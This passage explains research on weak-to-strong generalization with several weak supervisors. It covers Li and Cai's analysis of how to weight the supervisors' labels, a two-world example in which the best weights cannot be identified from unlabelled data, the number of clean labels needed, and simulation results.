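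Li and Cai's formulas also cover this kind of student, but they need an extra term because a student that shrinks the errors in its labels also shrinks the correct part. Suppose the right answer is 1 and the student always outputs half the value of its label. Trained on true labels, it outputs 0.5. Trained by a supervisor that wrongly labels the answer 2, it outputs 1, which is correct. The accuracy such a student reaches with true labels is therefore not an upper limit on the accuracy it can reach with a supervisor's labels.

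### Two worlds that look identical

The experimenter needs to know the inherited errors to use the better formula, but these depend on the unknown true answers. No amount of unlabelled data is enough to determine them. Li and Cai show this with an example in which two different sets of true answers produce exactly the same observations.

Each question has three independent features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. Supervisor 1 answers $2u+z+v$, and supervisor 2 answers $-2u+z-v$.

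| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | $\tfrac12 u + v$ | $-\tfrac12 u - v$ |
| Error of supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Best weights for supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8, 3/8 | 3/8, 5/8 |
| Student's error with the best weights | 2 | 2 |
| Student's error with equal weights | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Student's error with the other world's weights | 3 | 3 |

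If supervisor 1 has weight $t$, the student learns to answer $(4t-2)u + z$. In world 1 the right coefficient for $u$ is $\tfrac12$, so $t$ should be 5/8. In world 2 it is $-\tfrac12$, so $t$ should be 3/8. But the questions, the weak labels and every student the experimenter could train on them are identical in the two worlds. Any method of choosing the weights therefore leaves the student's expected error at least 0.25 above the best possible in at least one world. Equal weights leave it exactly 0.25 above in both, so no method does better in the worst case.

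Moving from world 1 to world 2 adds the same amount, $u+2v$, to both supervisors' errors, so comparing their labels can't reveal the change. This shared error can still change the best weights, because it can partly cancel one supervisor's own errors while adding to the other's. Agreement with the student, which the routing method in *Co-Supervised Learning* relies on, therefore can't identify the better teacher in general.

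Knowing the supervisors' accuracy would be enough to choose the weights in this example, but not in every example. In another of Li and Cai's constructions, both supervisors have an error of 5 in both worlds, and the experimenter knows exactly how each one learned from the truth. If negative weights aren't allowed, the student should still learn only from supervisor 1 in one world and only from supervisor 2 in the other, because the two truths differ in something that neither supervisor can represent but the student partly can.

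A label model can reduce the problem to a single unknown number, but only if each supervisor's errors are unrelated to what the other supervisors' students have learned. The experimenter can't check this condition without true labels.

### What clean labels cost

A small set of clean labels is enough to resolve the ambiguity, because most of the necessary information is already available. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the outputs of students trained on supervisors 1 and 2, and let $f$ be the truth. Expanding the squares gives

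$$\text{error}(s_1) - \text{error}(s_2) = \text{avg}(s_1^2) - \text{avg}(s_2^2) - 2\,\text{avg}\big(f\,(s_1 - s_2)\big).$$

The experimenter can calculate the first two averages from unlabelled data. Only the last one involves the truth, and the experimenter can estimate it by multiplying each clean label by the difference between the two students' outputs and averaging the products. In the two-world example, $s_1 - s_2$ is $4u$ and the first two averages cancel. The last average is 2 in world 1 and −2 in world 2, so even a rough estimate shows which supervisor is the better teacher.

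With $m$ supervisors, there are at most $m-1$ independent differences of this kind. Some may already be resolved, for instance because two supervisors produce identical students or because the experimenter knows how the supervisors were trained. If $d$ differences remain and there are $n$ clean labels, the expected extra error from choosing the weights imperfectly is at most

$$\frac{v\,d}{n},$$

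where $v$ is an upper limit on the average squared size of the clean labels. In the example with the table of weights, there is one difference between the two supervisors' students. If $v$ is 4, a hundred clean labels keep the expected loss below 0.04, compared with the 0.46 that the student loses when the experimenter weights by accuracy. Li and Cai also prove that no method can beat the $d/n$ rate in the worst case, although the constant in their lower bound is small.

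The size of the student doesn't appear in this formula. Choosing among five supervisors requires estimating at most four numbers, whether the student has a thousand features or a million.

Without special knowledge about the supervisors, the method is a version of stacking, a technique from the early 1990s:

1. Train a separate student on each supervisor's labels.
2. Run all the students on the examples with clean labels.
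3. Find the weights that make the students' combined output fit the clean labels best.
4. Use those weights to combine the students, or to combine the weak labels and train one student. For a linear student, the result is the same.

#### Clean labels for a separate decision

The experimenter may also want to know whether to train a student or use the combined labels directly. This depends on the part of the labels that the student leaves out, so it can require different information about the truth than choosing the weights does. If the experimenter knows that a student like the one in the two-world example can represent the truth, training it can't be worse than using the combined labels directly, but the best weights may still be unknown.

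In simulations, Li and Cai estimated how many clean labels it takes to have a 90% chance of deciding correctly for every supervisor. When the supervisors were copies of each other, about 100 to 110 labels were enough, however many supervisors there were. When they were unrelated, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for two supervisors to 749 for 256.

#### Training on the clean labels instead

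Someone with clean labels could also ignore the weak supervisors and train the student on those labels alone. Whether this works better than weighting the supervisors depends on how many clean labels there are and how good the best mixture of supervisors is.

In one of Li and Cai's simulated designs, the student has 50 features, there are eight unresolved differences, and even the best mixture leaves an error of 0.1. According to their formulas, with 64 clean labels the weighted supervisors give the student an error of 0.26. If the truth depends about equally on all 50 features, no method that uses only those 64 labels can get below 0.68 on average. With 1,000 clean labels, the error is 0.11 with the weighted supervisors and about 0.05 with the clean labels alone. The two approaches give the same error at about 400 clean labels.

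If the truth depends mostly on a few features, using clean labels alone becomes the better choice much sooner, after a few dozen labels in the simulation. Weak supervisors are therefore most useful when the task is complicated and true labels are scarce. The comparison omits a third option, combining the weak supervisors first and then using the clean labels to correct the student's remaining errors.

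Randomly chosen clean labels can also miss rare cases. A kind of question that makes up 1% of the data has a 37% chance of not appearing among 100 labels. If the supervisors differ mainly on those questions, the estimated weights may be wrong.

### How often accuracy misleads

Li and Cai simulated 2,000 sets of ten supervisors for each of two kinds of error to see how well a supervisor's accuracy predicts its value to the student. The student could represent 15 of 60 possible directions of error. When the errors pointed in random directions, the student inherited roughly a quarter of each supervisor's error, and the rank correlation between accuracy and value was 0.70. When the errors were structured, so that the student inherited nearly all of some supervisors' errors and almost none of others', the correlation fell to 0.34.

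These numbers depend on how much the inherited share varies in the simulation, so we can't use them to estimate how often accuracy is misleading in practice. Li and Cai leave that question to future work. Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity between supervisor and student doesn't answer it either, because it doesn't measure inherited error.

In WeakS-to-Strong, Cui and colleagues trained a student on each of their five supervisors separately, which allows a rough check of whether better supervisors produce better students. On the SciQ science questions with plain training, the supervisors ranked in the same order as their students by accuracy, a rank correlation of 1.0. The correlation was 0.5 with the confidence loss, and 0.1 on slot filling with either kind of training. Five supervisors with similar scores are far too few for a reliable estimate, but in the slot-filling experiment,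 which used real language models, supervisor quality hardly predicted which supervisor would teach best.

Li and Cai ran a further simulation to measure the extra error from choosing weights. They multiplied this error by the number of clean labels and divided by the noise variance, which should give roughly the number of unresolved differences. With two, four and eight differences, the results were 2.16, 4.27 and 8.65, very close to the exact predictions of 2.16, 4.31 and 8.63. This confirms the mathematics under its own assumptions, but all of Li and Cai's experiments use artificial data, and none involves a language model.

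### Where the theory stops

The theory assumes squared error and a linear student, so it applies to ordinary fine-tuning only as far as a linear approximation holds. It covers classification if the student learns class probabilities with squared error. Even a linear student falls outside the theory if the experimenter chooses a new stopping point or learning rate for each mixture of labels.

Several methods from earlier experiments break the assumptions in other ways. Majority votes and routing don't average the supervisors' labels with fixed weights. The confidence loss changes the targets based on the student's own predictions, so a student trained on mixed labels is no longer a mixture of separately trained students.

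The restriction to squared error is less severe for a single supervisor. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result of Charikar and colleagues to classification, but with an unusual training objective. It penalises a student most for giving a high probability to an answer the supervisor considers unlikely, whereas ordinary cross-entropy penalises it most for giving a low probability to an answer the supervisor considers likely. The student is also an average of many classifiers built on the same frozen model, about 100 in some experiments. Li and Cai list the extension to several supervisors and more general losses as an open problem.

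A first test on language models could stay within the theory's assumptions by freezing a strong model and training only its last layer with squared error. It could compare weighting the supervisors by accuracy, weighting them equally, and choosing the weights with a few hundred clean labels. Some of the supervisors should clearly differ in size. Repeating the comparison with full fine-tuning would show whether any advantage holds outside the linear case.
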